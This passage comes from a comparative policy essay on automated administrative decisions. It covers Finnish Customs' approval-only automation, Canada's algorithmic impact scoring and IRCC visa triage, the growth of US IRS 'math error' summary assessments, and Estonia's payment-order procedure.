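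The restriction fits the committee's worry about responsibility. An official has to check that the rules are lawful before approving their documentation, and a learned model's millions of numerical weights would be hard to check this way. A learned model might be more accurate than a written rule for some cases, but the law does not allow its use even then.

It also leaves a borderline case. A computer derives a decision tree from past cases, but an official could print the tree as a list of if/then conditions, check it and adopt it. Whether the official has then "drawn up" the rules is debatable. The definition's purpose suggests that careful checking might be enough, but its wording suggests otherwise.

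Finland's law, like Germany's, does not cover software that only helps an official. At the Finnish Patent and Registration Office (PRH), a computer drafts some decisions, which an officer then verifies and finalises. The office does not count this as automated decision-making.

### The deployment decision

Before an agency switches on an automated procedure, it must issue a deployment decision. The decision gives the reasons for automating, the legal provisions the agency applied, the documents it relied on, the planned starting date, the person who decided and a contact address. The agency publishes the decision on its website and must issue a new one if a change could affect whether automation is allowed.

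The supporting documentation must explain how the rules avoid discrimination and how the agency establishes the facts, hears the person concerned and gives reasons. For at least five years, the agency must be able to show which rules decided a case and at what stages a human took part. Named people are responsible for quality before and after launch, and the criminal law on official misconduct covers public employees who carry out these tasks. Power over individual cases passed to system designers in the Dutch agencies, and Finland makes the people who hold such power identifiable and legally liable.

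Finnish Customs made about 13.7 million decisions in 2024, and about 13.4 million (98%) were automatic. Both the number and the share of automatic decisions are still growing. A handful of deployment decisions cover them, with separate ones for import, export, entry and temporary storage, transit, corrections, and the registration of traders.

Suppose someone in Helsinki orders a lamp from outside the EU and files an import declaration. If software accepts the declaration, it releases the lamp and sets any duty and tax. An official takes over if the case meets a risk criterion or is selected by a random check. If Customs does not accept the declaration, an official hears the customer and issues the decision. Officials also handle all sanctions.

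This is approval-only automation, in which software may grant a request but must pass a possible refusal to a person. Customs makes two exceptions. Its software may accept or reject a request to cancel an import declaration before clearance. It also closes a case if the customer does nothing by the deadline. The customer cannot have that closure reviewed but can file a new declaration.

In customs, approval can work against the customer. Customs approves the declaration as the customer filed it, so if the buyer of the lamp enters too high a price, the software may accept the figure and charge too much. Because nothing was refused, no official has a reason to check. The buyer can ask Customs for a review, but must first notice the error.

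The corrections unit, which changes declarations after clearance, has a narrower list. It automates certain statistical amendments if they don't affect the taxable value and the applicant has not asked to change the country of origin or the commodity code. These criteria cover what is at stake as well as whether a rule exists. The unit also uses the statute's second route, in which an official examines the case and sends the customer a proposed decision. The computer confirms the decision if the customer agrees or lets the deadline pass.

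Finland's Parliament has already expanded once what may be automated. The general law bars automated decisions on requests for review, but eight months after that ban took effect, an amendment to the Customs Act, in force since 1 January 2024, let Customs approve some of these requests automatically. An official must still make any adverse decision. Parliament made this change openly, whereas the rise in Baden-Württemberg's automatic tax assessments needed no vote.

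Other agencies have set different limits on automation. Traficom, the transport and communications agency, automates cases that it opens itself as well as applications. A rule that only approvals may be automated gives little guidance in cases the agency opens, because there may be no request to grant. Traficom sends every request for review, and any case that needs further investigation, to an official. According to *Automated decision-making*, from the Legal Register Centre (Oikeusrekisterikeskus), each type of matter at the centre gets its own decision on automation, and people can seek a review of an automated refusal.

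Publication helps only if someone reads the documents and can act on them. A comparative report from the Nordic Council of Ministers found that courts in the region play little part in overseeing digital administration and that ombudsmen take the lead. The Finnish reform also began with an ombudsman. Complainants can now point to a published decision and a responsible official, which taxpayers could not do in 2018.

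### Finland considers learning systems

The Finnish government wants to go further and has promised in its programme to make official decisions by AI possible. On 10 December 2025, the justice ministry opened a study of what that would require. According to Oikeusministeriö's *Tekoälyn hyödyntäminen hallintomenettelyssä* (2025), the study covers the procedure from the opening of a case to the final decision. It runs until the end of 2027, with an interim report due by the end of 2026. The ministry will consider whether to draft a law only after consultation.

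The constitutional questions on its list include equality, privacy, good administration and official liability, so the objections of 2018 and 2019 are being considered again. Demand is less clear, since an earlier finance ministry project found that agencies had not yet raised many concrete needs to use AI to make decisions.

The rules on advice are changing sooner. Since 2023 Finnish agencies have been allowed to use chatbots for advice if they check the content in advance, tell users they are exchanging messages with a machine, and offer contact with a person. A bill from the Finnish government (2026) would replace or adjust these rules from 1 January 2027 or soon after. Oikeusministeriö (2026) objected that the draft bill identified no negative effects on the public and gave too little detail on what happens when a machine gives wrong advice. Someone who doesn't apply because a chatbot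 wrongly advised against it receives no decision that could be reviewed.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages the federal administration, issued its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. New systems have had to comply since April 2020. The latest amendment, dated 24 June 2025, strengthened transparency, senior officials' accountability, and testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

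The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies the directive to systems that replace or assist human judgement, even if they only produce a score or a summary for an officer. It excludes software that performs calculations or applies a straightforward statutory criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. The directive therefore would not cover the simplest software that Finland regulates. Finland, however, would not let a learning system that Canada permits make a final decision alone. The directive also does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, because of the agency's own statute, so it leaves out the tax cases that took up so much of the German debate.

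A department that wants to use a system within the directive's scope fills in a questionnaire. The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 75. The risk score as a percentage of the maximum gives the impact level:

| Level | Impact | Score |
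|---|---|---|
| I | Little to none | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% |
| III | High | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% |

The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* allows systems at levels I and II to decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, people must intervene at specific points in the process, and a human must make the final decision. Level III systems also need approval from the department's deputy head, and level IV systems need approval from the Treasury Board.

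Good safeguards can move a system across that boundary. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points deducts 15% from the system's risk score. A system with 95 risk points is at 56%, which is level III. If it earns 60 of the 75 mitigation points, its score falls to 80.75, or 48%, which is level II, and it no longer needs a human for the final decision. The discount has some logic, because consultation, audit trails and data checks reduce risk. But the formula lets a department substitute these measures for a person who reads the file, which is a different kind of protection.

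The "impact level" only partly measures what a person stands to lose. Questions about the data carry up to 55 points, those about the impact on people and the environment 52, and those about the decision itself only 8. A system that scored the maximum for both impact and decision, but nothing elsewhere, would have 60 points, or 36%, and stay at level II. No real system would score quite like that, since any system that affects people so seriously would probably use personal data and score points for it.

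Departments answer the questions about their own systems, much as AI providers in the European Union assess some of theirs. Under the instructions, a department that does not know an answer chooses the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because an unknown safeguard earns no credit, but on risk questions it can give a department that has not investigated a danger a lower score than one that has. Publishing the results and having outsiders review systems at the higher levels provide some check on this.

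### How Canada sorts visa applications

The best-known system under the directive sorts applications for temporary resident visas, which visitors from many countries need. Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), first tried it on online applications from China in 2017, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration* on the immigration lawyer's blog Meurrens on Immigration. Regular use for China and India began in 2018. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) says these countries were chosen because they had a high number of applications. IRCC therefore first selected cases for automation by volume, and the model then identified the simple ones.

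An applicant must be eligible, which includes persuading IRCC that they will leave at the end of the visit, and admissible, which means not being barred for a reason such as a criminal record. The software assesses only eligibility. It sorts applications into tiers by complexity and automatically determines that some of the simplest meet the eligibility requirements. An officer then checks admissibility and makes the final decision, and may reopen eligibility if new information comes up. Officers assess both eligibility and admissibility for all other applications, and only officers can refuse an application.

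IRCC sorts applications using decision trees that it trained on past cases. A tree divides the cases by one characteristic, then divides each group by another, until the cases in a group mostly had the same outcome. If officers almost always approved the cases in one group, a new application that falls into it is a natural candidate for automatic approval. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared IRCC's published assessment with what applicants write online, and found little detail in the assessment about which characteristics the system uses.

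"Routine" here means that an application resembles those that officers used to approve. This is a statistical version of Simon's test, and it needs no agreement about what the law requires. IRCC's own descriptions obscure this. IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, distinguishes automation based on human rules from automation that uses AI to learn and make decisions, and says that IRCC does not use the second kind. It also lists predictive analytics for sorting applications among the department's uses of AI. The two descriptions can both be defensible if staff review the tree's branches and approve them as rules, but the first omits that the branches came from past decisions.

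The National Research Council, a federal research body, reviewed the system and praised the decision trees for their transparency. Refusals made up a small share of the training cases, so the developers had to rebalance the data to keep the model from learning to always predict approval. The reviewers suggested trying more complex models, which might have been more accurate, but IRCC kept the trees because it could explain them. The reviewers also supported retraining the models every three months, so what counts as routine can change several times a year without a new policy.

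That review dates from 2018, so it cannot have covered the model for the rest of the world, which IRCC introduced in January 2022 when it updated the models for China and India. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026) acknowledges that the review does not cover everything the directive requires.

The visa system turned out to be the first of several. IRCC's briefing gives these dates for tools that can find an applicant eligible:

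| Date | Applications |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Visitor visas from China and India |
| Spring 2021 | Spouses and partners already in Canada |
| January 2022 | Visitor visas from all other countries |
| October 2022 | Extended stays for visitors in Canada |
| Late 2023 | International Experience Canada work permits |
| May 2024 | Spouses and partners abroad |

The briefing cites section 186.1 of the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act, which lets IRCC use automated systems to make decisions, so the department did not need a new statute for each step.

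New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that IRCC's tools sort hundreds of thousands of temporary resident applications a year. *IRCC Officers Using Advanced Data Analytics to sort and process TRVs*, from the consultants' site MyConsultant, reports that the software sorts routine files 87% faster than officers alone. That figure does not measure whether the software approved the right people. New Canadian Media also reports that no independent review has examined whether the triage treats some groups worse than others.

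In 2022 a parliamentary committee investigated why approval rates for study permits had fallen as low as 27% among French-speaking African applicants, and concluded that racial bias was a factor. This finding about study permits does not show that the visitor-visa models are biased, but a model trained on officers' decisions can reproduce their prejudices, even if nationality is not an input. IRCC says it reviewed the approval rules extensively for bias, but Das and colleagues note that many of the documents behind such assurances are not public.

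### What approval-only automation leaves to the officer

IRCC rated the visa system at level II and its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the machine can only approve applications. This argument is persuasive because if the model wrongly treats a simple application as complicated, the applicant still gets the individual assessment that everyone used to get. If the machine could refuse applications, the same mistake would cancel the trip. An approve-only system also requires its designer to identify only some of the cases in Hart's core.

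One weakness is that applicants the software does not approve will usually wait longer than those it does. Whether they also wait longer than before depends on what the department does with the time it saves. If officers work on the remaining files, everyone may gain. IRCC says that it redirects officers to complex cases. If it instead handles more applications with the same staff, complex files may move no faster. Waiting times for each tier, before and after the change, would show whether these applicants now wait longer.

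A visa delay alone can make someone miss a wedding or a birth. Das and colleagues quote a pregnant woman in Canada who wanted her parents with her in November and did not know whether to apply again after a refusal. The researchers collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums, but only about 5% belonged to the clusters specifically about visitor visas, and people with smooth applications have little reason to post. The posts therefore illustrate how much harm a delay can do, but they can't be used to estimate how often the triage causes one.

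The second weakness is that officers assess eligibility only in the files the software has not already found eligible. Suppose officers would refuse 200 of 1,000 applications, and the software finds 500 of the others eligible. The officers then assess the remaining 500 and still refuse 200, so their refusal rate rises from 20% to 40% although the applicants are the same. An officer who gets used to refusing two files in five may become more suspicious of the next one.

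IRCC has tried to prevent this by withholding the triage rules and the system's analysis from officers. That helps, but an officer who has to assess eligibility can infer that the software did not approve it. The department trains officers to understand that a missing automatic approval is no reason to refuse, but training may not be enough if they are in a hurry. The immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed told New Canadian Media that officers appear to spend less than two minutes on each temporary resident application, based on internal figures. She believes that they look for reasons to refuse a file once the system has marked it as high-risk. This is her judgement as a practitioner, and she has seen references to risk indicators in only a handful of the thousands of refusal files she has reviewed. However, IRCC keeps the triage result from officers, so their notes would be unlikely to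 show its influence.

A refused applicant receives written reasons, can ask IRCC to reconsider, and can go to the Federal Court. Yameena Ansari, another lawyer, says that there is no formal way to challenge the triage classification and no simple note in the file showing whether it affected the decision. The court can examine whether the officer justified the refusal, but a judge who sees only the officer's reasons will learn little about the triage. A similar dispute in the United Kingdom ended before a court could rule. *When is a decision automated?* recounts how the Home Office argued that its visa streaming tool only allocated applications, then promised to stop using it in August 2020.

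People who are wrongly approved do not complain, but random checks can find these errors, as with German tax returns. Finnish Customs also uses random checks. If IRCC added an unmarked random sample of files that the software would have approved to the officers' ordinary queue, officers could also no longer assume that every file they saw had failed to qualify for automatic approval. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft for the latest amendment, proposed that departments record complaints and every time a human overrides a system. These records would be useful, but they would miss cases in which an officer wrongly follows the software's sorting.

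In both countries, approval-only automation is mostly the agency's own choice. Finland's general law permits automated refusals as long as people can have them reviewed, but Customs has chosen not to automate refusals, with a few exceptions. Canada's directive lets a level II system decide without direct human involvement, and the immigration act, as IRCC describes it, does not distinguish between approving and refusing. To have software refuse visas, IRCC would have to complete the questionnaire again, and the new answers might raise the system to level III, where a human must make the final decision. If the score stayed at 50% or below, the directive would not prevent automated refusals.

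## United States: how "math error" grew in tax law

Finnish Customs and Canada's immigration department mostly let software approve requests and leave refusals to people. American tax law has a category that works the other way round. If a return contains a "mathematical or clerical error", the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) may add tax at once, without first giving the taxpayer access to the Tax Court, which tax lawyers call a summary assessment. Congress created the category in 1926 for arithmetic mistakes. It now covers 27 types of error, several of which depend on records outside the return.

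The law does not mention computers, and an employee may well look at an entry that a computer has flagged. In the 2026 filing season the IRS held back about 4.2 million individual returns so that an employee could review an error, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate's *Objectives Report to Congress*. The IRS itself had made some of these errors when typing up paper returns. But the employee only has to deal with the flagged entry, a computer generates the notice, and nobody has to find out whether the taxpayer was entitled to the money.

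Most of the published evidence on math errors comes from the National Taxpayer Advocate's office, an independent body inside the IRS whose job is to take the taxpayer's side. It helps taxpayers and recommends legislation.

### Ninety days or sixty

Section 6213 of the *Internal Revenue Code* contains both tracks. Ordinarily, the IRS must mail a notice of deficiency before it can add tax to what a return shows. The taxpayer then has 90 days to petition the Tax Court, or 150 if the notice goes abroad. The IRS may not assess or collect the extra tax during that time or, if the taxpayer petitions, before the court's decision is final. For most people, this is the only way to have a judge review a tax dispute before they pay.

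Suppose a father files his 2025 return in March 2026 and claims a $2,000 credit for his daughter, but swaps two digits of her Social Security number. The IRS notices that the number does not match and wants the $2,000 back.

| Date in 2026 | Ordinary track | Math error track |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | IRS mails a notice of deficiency for $2,000 | IRS mails a math error notice and assesses $2,000 |
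| 3 August | | Last day to ask the IRS to cancel the assessment |
| 2 September | Last day to petition the Tax Court | |
| 1 October | | If he asked in time and the IRS still wants the money, it mails a notice of deficiency |
| 30 December | | Last day to petition the Tax Court |

The IRS may not seize anything during the first 60 days of the math error track. If the father objects by 3 August, he does not have to give a reason. The IRS must cancel (or "abate") the assessment and go back to the ordinary track if it still thinks he owes the money. If he writes on 10 August instead, he generally has to pay the $2,000, claim it back, wait for a refusal or for six months without an answer, and then sue in a federal district court or the Court of Federal Claims, which few people would do for $2,000.

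A taxpayer who ignores the mail loses access to the Tax Court on either track. On the ordinary track, the letter allows him to go to the court, while on the math error track the father must first request that letter and has a month less to do it. In principle, this is a generous way to reach a human, because one request without any argument undoes the decision, but it works only if he understands the notice.

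### From sums to databases

The 1926 law covered mistakes such as 2 + 2 = 5. In 1976 Congress widened "mathematical" to "mathematical or clerical" and defined the term by listing five types of error. The same law gave taxpayers the right to have an assessment cancelled if they asked within 60 days, and required every notice to explain the error.

The National Taxpayer Advocate's *Why Correctible Error Authority Raises Significant Taxpayer Rights Concerns* describes the example Congress had in mind. A taxpayer enters six dependants on one line of a return and lists seven on another. The IRS writes that it is using six and asks for corrected information if there is a seventh. The taxpayer can see the problem by checking their copy of the return, because both numbers are on it.

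Later additions moved away from that model. The running total in this table is derived from the U.S. Code's amendment notes and, for 2025, from its section *Restrictions applicable to deficiencies; petition to Tax Court*.

| Year | What Congress added | Types in force | What an official might otherwise have had to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Misused tax tables, contradictory entries, missing information, amounts over a fixed limit | 5 | Which of two entries is right |
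| 1996 | Missing identification numbers for dependants, childcare and the earned income credit; unpaid self-employment tax | 8 | Whether the dependant exists |
| 1997 | Missing numbers for child and education credits; missing information after an improper earlier claim | 11 | Whether someone who once claimed wrongly now qualifies |
| 1998 | Ages that do not fit the number given | 12 | How old the person is |
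| 2001 | Children who live with the other parent according to a child support registry | 13 | Where the child lived |
| 2009 | Conditions of the homebuyer credit and another temporary credit | 16 | Whether the papers prove a purchase |
| 2015 | Invalid taxpayer numbers; claims for two more credits during a ban | 17 | Whether the person now qualifies |
| 2022 | Missing product and vehicle numbers and energy audit papers | 22 | Whether the car or appliance qualifies |
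| 2025 | Missing Social Security numbers for five new or revised tax breaks | 27 | Who is claiming |

Congress has shortened the list of math errors only once, in 2014, when it removed two of the types added in 2009 because the credits they covered had expired. The five types added in 2025 include ones for the new deductions for tips, overtime and older taxpayers.

The amendment notes give the date of each addition but not who requested it. Most additions, however, came in the same law that created or tightened the tax break. In the Senate Finance Committee's 2025 bill text, for example, one subsection makes the deduction for older people depend on a Social Security number, and the next makes a missing number a mathematical or clerical error. The people who wrote the tax break thus decided, before anyone had claimed it, that a mistake in claiming it would count as clerical.

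The most important change came in 1998, when Congress expanded an existing type of error by adding that a number counts as missing if it differs from the records of the agency that issued it. Until then, someone could find nearly every error on the list by reading the return. The father's swapped digits are an error only because a computer compares them with a database. The comparison reliably shows that the number is wrong, but it doesn't show whether he has a daughter who lives with him.

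The homebuyer credit involved a type of error that looked simple but wasn't. Congress made it a math error to leave out the settlement statement, the paper that records the sale of a house. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *Correctible Error Authority Part 2* describes how the IRS at first accepted a statement only if it showed every party's name and signature, the address, the price and the date. The agency then learned that some states do not require a complete address or both signatures, and reversed its position. The IRS estimated that problems with the credit delayed more than 128,000 returns in the 2011 filing season. Related cases at the Advocate's office rose from 669 to 4,299 in a year.

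A clerk or a machine can check whether a settlement statement is attached, but whether the statement is adequate depends on the property law of fifty states. The Advocate had recommended using math error authority only when the statement was missing and leaving questions of adequacy to the ordinary process.

Congress was more careful with the child support registry. It delayed the 2001 provision until 2004 and ordered a study of the data first. Up to 40% of the cases that researchers selected solely from the registry were wrong, according to an unpublished Treasury report cited by the National Taxpayer Advocate. The registry records what a court ordered about support, and a child may have moved since. As of about 2017, the IRS had never used this type of math error, although it is still on the list. An agency can therefore decline to automate a type of case that the legislature has approved,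 and I think the IRS was right to do so here.

Under the bans added in 2015, a taxpayer who claimed certain credits with "reckless or intentional disregard" of the rules cannot claim them for the next two years, and a claim made during the ban is now a math error. Checking whether a ban is on file is clerical work, but imposing one requires judging what the taxpayer was thinking. Yet the IRS imposes some two-year bans automatically, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate's *2026 Purple Book* (2025), a collection of proposals for Congress. Three studies by the Advocate's office also found that managers had often not approved bans when the agency's rules required it.

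Eligible taxpayers who received a two-year ban from the earned income credit in 2024 lost credits that averaged 26% of their adjusted gross income. It is also unclear whether the Tax Court can review a ban, because the ban takes effect in later years and the court generally considers only the tax year in dispute.

### How often the IRS had to reverse itself

The best evidence on error rates concerns exemptions for dependent children. In 2010 the IRS used math error authority to disallow these exemptions on about 300,000 returns. It later had to reverse about 55% of the adjustments, according to the IRS's *National Taxpayer Advocate Delivers Annual Report to Congress*. The release counts 184,000 corrected errors, which is more than 55% of 300,000, presumably because one return can contain several.

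For the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *2011 Annual Report to Congress* (2011), researchers then examined a statistically valid sample of accounts in which the IRS had reversed all or part of an adjustment. In 56% of these cases, the IRS could have resolved the discrepancy from its own files, often because the correct number was on the previous year's return. The agency reversed 55 of every 100 adjustments in whole or in part, and a few minutes of research could have prevented about 31 of those adjustments.

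The IRS was usually right that the return contained a wrong number, but in 55% of cases it was wrong about the credit. The other 45% include both people who were not entitled to the exemption and people who were but never answered the letter. Nobody knows how large the second group is, so the share of wrong results could be higher than 55%. The study covers only one kind of error in one year, so it is weak evidence about plain arithmetic mistakes, where a reversal rate near this would be surprising.

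In the 2018 annual report, the Advocate objected that the IRS had started using math error authority after it had finished processing returns. The report listed this among taxpayers' most serious problems and concluded that the agency had "failed to exercise self-restraint". A correction during processing means a smaller refund, but by the time of a later correction the taxpayer may have spent the refund, now has a debt, and perhaps can no longer find the papers. The list of error types had not changed, but the case for speed is weaker after processing. The report also found that notices had improved somewhat but were still confusing.

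### Who may add a type

Treasury, the IRS's parent department, has repeatedly asked Congress for the power to add types of error by regulation. Both the Obama and the first Trump administrations included the idea in their budget proposals, under the name "correctable errors". The National Taxpayer Advocate says the power would cover returns that disagree with a government database, claim more than a lifetime limit, or lack a document required by statute. The Advocate adds that Treasury could name other third-party databases in its regulations.

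Treasury's first argument is cost. The ordinary process usually involves an audit by letter, then a notice of deficiency, and possibly a court case, while a math error notice takes one letter. The IRS processed about 139 million individual returns in the 2026 season, and its workforce had fallen from about 102,000 to 74,000 in a year. It can audit only a small fraction of returns. If a discrepancy is too small to justify an audit, the IRS's realistic choice is between making a summary assessment and paying a claim that the government's own records contradict.

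Speed also matters because money is much easier to withhold than to recover. The Journal of Accountancy's *Tax provisions in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* links to a finding by Treasury's tax inspector general that the IRS had been unable to prevent $213 million in improper earned income credits to people whose Social Security numbers did not entitle them to work. A check against Social Security records could stop such a payment before it goes out. Treasury estimated that its proposal would raise significant revenue. Early correction can also help taxpayers who made an honest mistake, since a smaller refund in April is easier to cope with than a bill with interest two years later.

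The proposal would also be more flexible. Congress adds types of math error one statute at a time, usually when it is busy with something else, so a type that uses a new database or targets a new kind of false claim has to wait for the next tax bill. Treasury could add one within months, and could withdraw a type that worked badly. Taxpayers would presumably keep their right to undo an adjustment within 60 days without giving a reason. If that right works, an honest taxpayer could reverse a mistaken adjustment with a phone call.

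Despite the long dispute, the Advocate considers summary assessment appropriate when a taxpayer exceeds an annual or lifetime cap, omits a required schedule, or files a return that conflicts with reliable government data such as Social Security records. The Advocate objects to letting Treasury and the IRS decide alone which data are reliable, since they would get the savings while taxpayers would bear the cost of the mistakes.

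The National Taxpayer Advocate compares using non-tax data to denying someone's mortgage deduction because a telephone directory lists a different address. Even an accurate directory was compiled earlier and for another purpose, and it does not show whether the person qualifies. Australia's Robodebt scheme also began with a mismatch between records that agencies had collected for different purposes.

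Some of the databases go beyond ordinary records. The IRS's Dependent Database, for example, combines several data sets with rules of thumb to estimate how likely a family claim is to be wrong. The Advocate's staff have seen taxpayers qualify even though their returns broke nearly all of these rules. The database is useful for choosing whom to audit, because an audit gives the person a chance to explain. If the IRS used it to add tax at once, people would owe money on the basis of a suspicion. A claim would then count as routine because most claims like it are wrong, much as Canada's visa software treats an application as simple because officers approved most applications like it.

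The National Taxpayer Advocate proposes four tests for assessments based on clerical errors, all of which a case would have to meet:

1. The return disagrees with reliable government data.
2. The notice clearly describes the discrepancy and how to contest it.
3. The IRS has searched everything in its possession that could explain the discrepancy.
4. The IRS does not have to evaluate documents to reach a decision.

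Before using any new criterion or data source, Treasury would also have to evaluate its reliability for that purpose, in consultation with the Advocate, and publish the result.

The tests sort the earlier examples sensibly. The child support registry fails the first, and the homebuyer's settlement statement fails the fourth. The father's swapped digits pass the first and the fourth, but if last year's return has the right number, the IRS would have found it under the third and never sent him a notice. The third test is unusual among tests for automation, in this field and others, because it requires the agency to check its own records first. Most require only that the rule be clear.

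The list sets no threshold for "reliable". Recommendations from 2011 and 2014 also proposed restricting math error authority wherever the IRS has to cancel a high share of its adjustments. This test has an advantage over the others because it is based on results. It would have caught the problem with the 2010 dependant adjustments, whatever anyone had thought of the data beforehand.

Leaving the power with Congress does not guarantee good types, since Congress approved both the registry and the settlement statement. It also added five types in 2025 alone, raising the total from the 22 in the National Taxpayer Advocate's *2025 Purple Book* to 27. The study that Congress ordered before the registry type took effect protected parents from it. As a compromise, Congress could let Treasury propose types but require a published study of that kind each time. German tax law gives the administration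 similar freedom to choose which returns are processed without an official, but taxpayers there do not lose access to a court as a result.

### Five million notices without a deadline

The 60-day right is supposed to make up for everything a summary assessment leaves out. The pandemic tested whether it does. In 2020 and 2021 the IRS paid tax credits in advance, based on old returns, because people needed the money quickly. Taxpayers then had to claim whatever they were still owed on their next return. Millions of these claims disagreed with the agency's records, and the IRS corrected them as math errors. According to the National Taxpayer Advocate, more than five million of the notices left out the sentence about the 60 days, so they didn't tell recipients about a right they still had by law.

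Some people objected in time without success. Nina Olson, National Taxpayer Advocate from 2001 to 2019, collected cases in 2024 from legal clinics for low-income taxpayers. One client had separated from her spouse in 2018 and lived with her son in public housing. In 2021 the IRS denied her claim for the pandemic credit. It promised in its letter to reverse the change if she contacted the agency within 60 days, even if she gave no explanation.

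Her representative filed a protest in October 2021. Eight months later the IRS replied that it had already made the payments and that she would have to take the matter to a civil court. The agency neither cancelled the assessment nor sent a notice of deficiency, so she could not go to the Tax Court. The case was still open in 2024.

The IRS told the office of Representative Gwen Moore that the law does not require it to cancel an assessment immediately. If a taxpayer reports that a payment never arrived, the agency first traces the payment, which can take months or years. Olson has the better argument on the wording, because the statute says that the IRS "shall abate the assessment" when it receives the request. The IRS understandably does not want to pay the same credit twice, but it can still trace the payment after cancelling the assessment and send a notice of deficiency if it finds that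 the taxpayer was paid.

The clinics' cases show that the 60-day right can fail even for people who have done everything correctly and have a lawyer. This weakens the best argument for correctable errors, which is that an honest taxpayer can fix a wrong adjustment with just a phone call. The cases are not a representative sample, so they do not show how many people the IRS treated this way.

### Clearer notices, the same list

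Congress responded to the complaints about notices with the Internal Revenue Service Math and Taxpayer Help Act (*Public Law 119–39*, 2025). Both houses passed it without a recorded vote, and the president signed it on 25 November 2025. Its rules on notices apply to those sent more than a year after that date, so they have only just taken effect.

A notice must now describe the error in plain language, identify the line of the return where it occurred, and show how the correction changes each affected amount. The last day to object must appear in bold 14-point type next to the taxpayer's address on the first page. A list of possible errors no longer counts as an explanation. Nearly forty years after Congress gave its example of the six or seven dependants, the IRS was still sending notices that, for instance, reported a mistake in the number of exemptions "and/or" in the calculation. The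 IRS must now also notify the taxpayer when it cancels an assessment.

The National Taxpayer Advocate's *A Win for Taxpayers* (2025) gives an example of the new style of notice. The IRS would name line 30 of the return and explain that, according to its records, the taxpayer has already received the full pandemic credit. This is much better than just saying that the credit contains an error. But the mother in public housing could have received this same clear notice, and it would still have been wrong if the payment had gone to her husband.

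The act does not change the list of error types. It neither gives Treasury the power to add to the list nor rules out doing so in the future. The IRS still does not have to search its own files before it sends a notice, taxpayers still have 60 days to respond, and the law sets no deadline for the agency to cancel an assessment. Americans abroad get 150 days to answer a notice of deficiency but still only 60 to answer a math error notice. The National Taxpayer Advocate has asked Congress to give them another 60 days.

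The act should make it easier for taxpayers to object. It required the IRS to let them do so in writing, electronically, by telephone and in person by May 2026. In June, the National Taxpayer Advocate was still asking for a secure electronic channel that would give people instant proof that they had met the deadline. During the 2026 filing season, employees answered only 59% of calls to the IRS's main account lines and 34% of calls to its other lines.

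By May 2027 the IRS must also send a statistically significant share of the notices by certified or registered mail and report the results to Congress. The report must give the number of errors and cancelled assessments for each type on the list. Congress could then see which types produce mostly correct adjustments and which do not, as happened with dependants in 2010. Congress has been adding to the list since 1976 without regular figures of this kind.

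## Estonia: small debts and the judges who took a case type back

In March 2019 *Wired* reported that Estonia was building a "robot judge" for small claims under €7,000. The World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* repeated the story. According to these reports, the justice ministry had asked the country's chief data officer, Ott Velsberg, to design software that would read the documents in a case and reach a decision, which a human judge could then revise.

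The Estonian Ministry of Justice corrected the story almost three years later, in *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022). The ministry called Wired's article misleading and denied that the Estonian public sector had ever had such a project or wanted one.

The ministry did plan to automate the order for payment. This is a court order to pay a debt, issued on the creditor's statement unless the debtor objects. A single department at the Haapsalu courthouse handles these orders for the whole country, and they make up about half of all civil cases. The ministry thought the process could eventually run by itself because it is "a simple procedure with few defined procedural steps".

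This plan was more modest than a robot judge, which would have had to weigh evidence. But the ministry had called only the procedure simple, and the debts that go through it can be complicated. An unpaid phone bill goes through the same few steps as a loan the lender should never have granted.

### How silence becomes a court order

*Effective Protection of Consumers by the UCTD in Order for Payment Procedure* (Kalamees and Sein, 2020) uses an invented case to show how the Estonian procedure works. Paul rents a Tesla for four days at €199 a day. If he exceeds a speed limit by more than 40 km/h, his contract adds a penalty of €100, plus €10 for every km/h over the limit. The car records him driving at 111 km/h where the limit is 70. The company demands €796 in rent and €510 in penalties, and Paul refuses to pay anything.

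The company fills in an online form, entering the two sums, choosing the type of contract from a menu and briefly describing what happened. It must name at least one piece of evidence but does not attach it. It also confirms that its statements are true, knowing that a deliberate lie may be a crime. The software rejects a form with an empty required field and checks the parties' details against official registers. The fee is 3% of the claim, with a minimum of €65, according to the *Cross-Regional Court Performance Assessment*, a country report by the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. This company would pay the minimum.

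The court has ten working days to respond. An assistant judge, who is a court official and not a judge, checks that the form is complete and that the procedure covers this kind of claim, but presumes that the company's statements are correct. Interest and penalties together may not exceed the main debt, and since 2018 the court has had to refuse a consumer claim if the rate of late interest is more than three times the statutory rate. Paul's claim meets the first limit because €510 is less than the €796 main debt, and theSecond limit doesn't apply to his penalty because it is not interest. The claim therefore passes without anyone examining the penalty, which Kalamees and Sein consider unreasonably high and therefore invalid.

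The court then sends Paul a proposal for payment with an objection form. He has 15 days to object, or 30 if he receives it abroad, and can do so without giving a reason. If he objects, the case normally becomes an ordinary lawsuit. The company must then substantiate its claim, and a judge must check the penalty clause even if Paul never mentions it.

If Paul neither pays nor objects, the court issues the order and the company can enforce it immediately. He can still appeal, but the European e-Justice Portal's *European payment order* lists only a few grounds, including that he did not receive the proposal in time through no fault of his own, that he had a good reason for not objecting, or that the claim is clearly unfounded.

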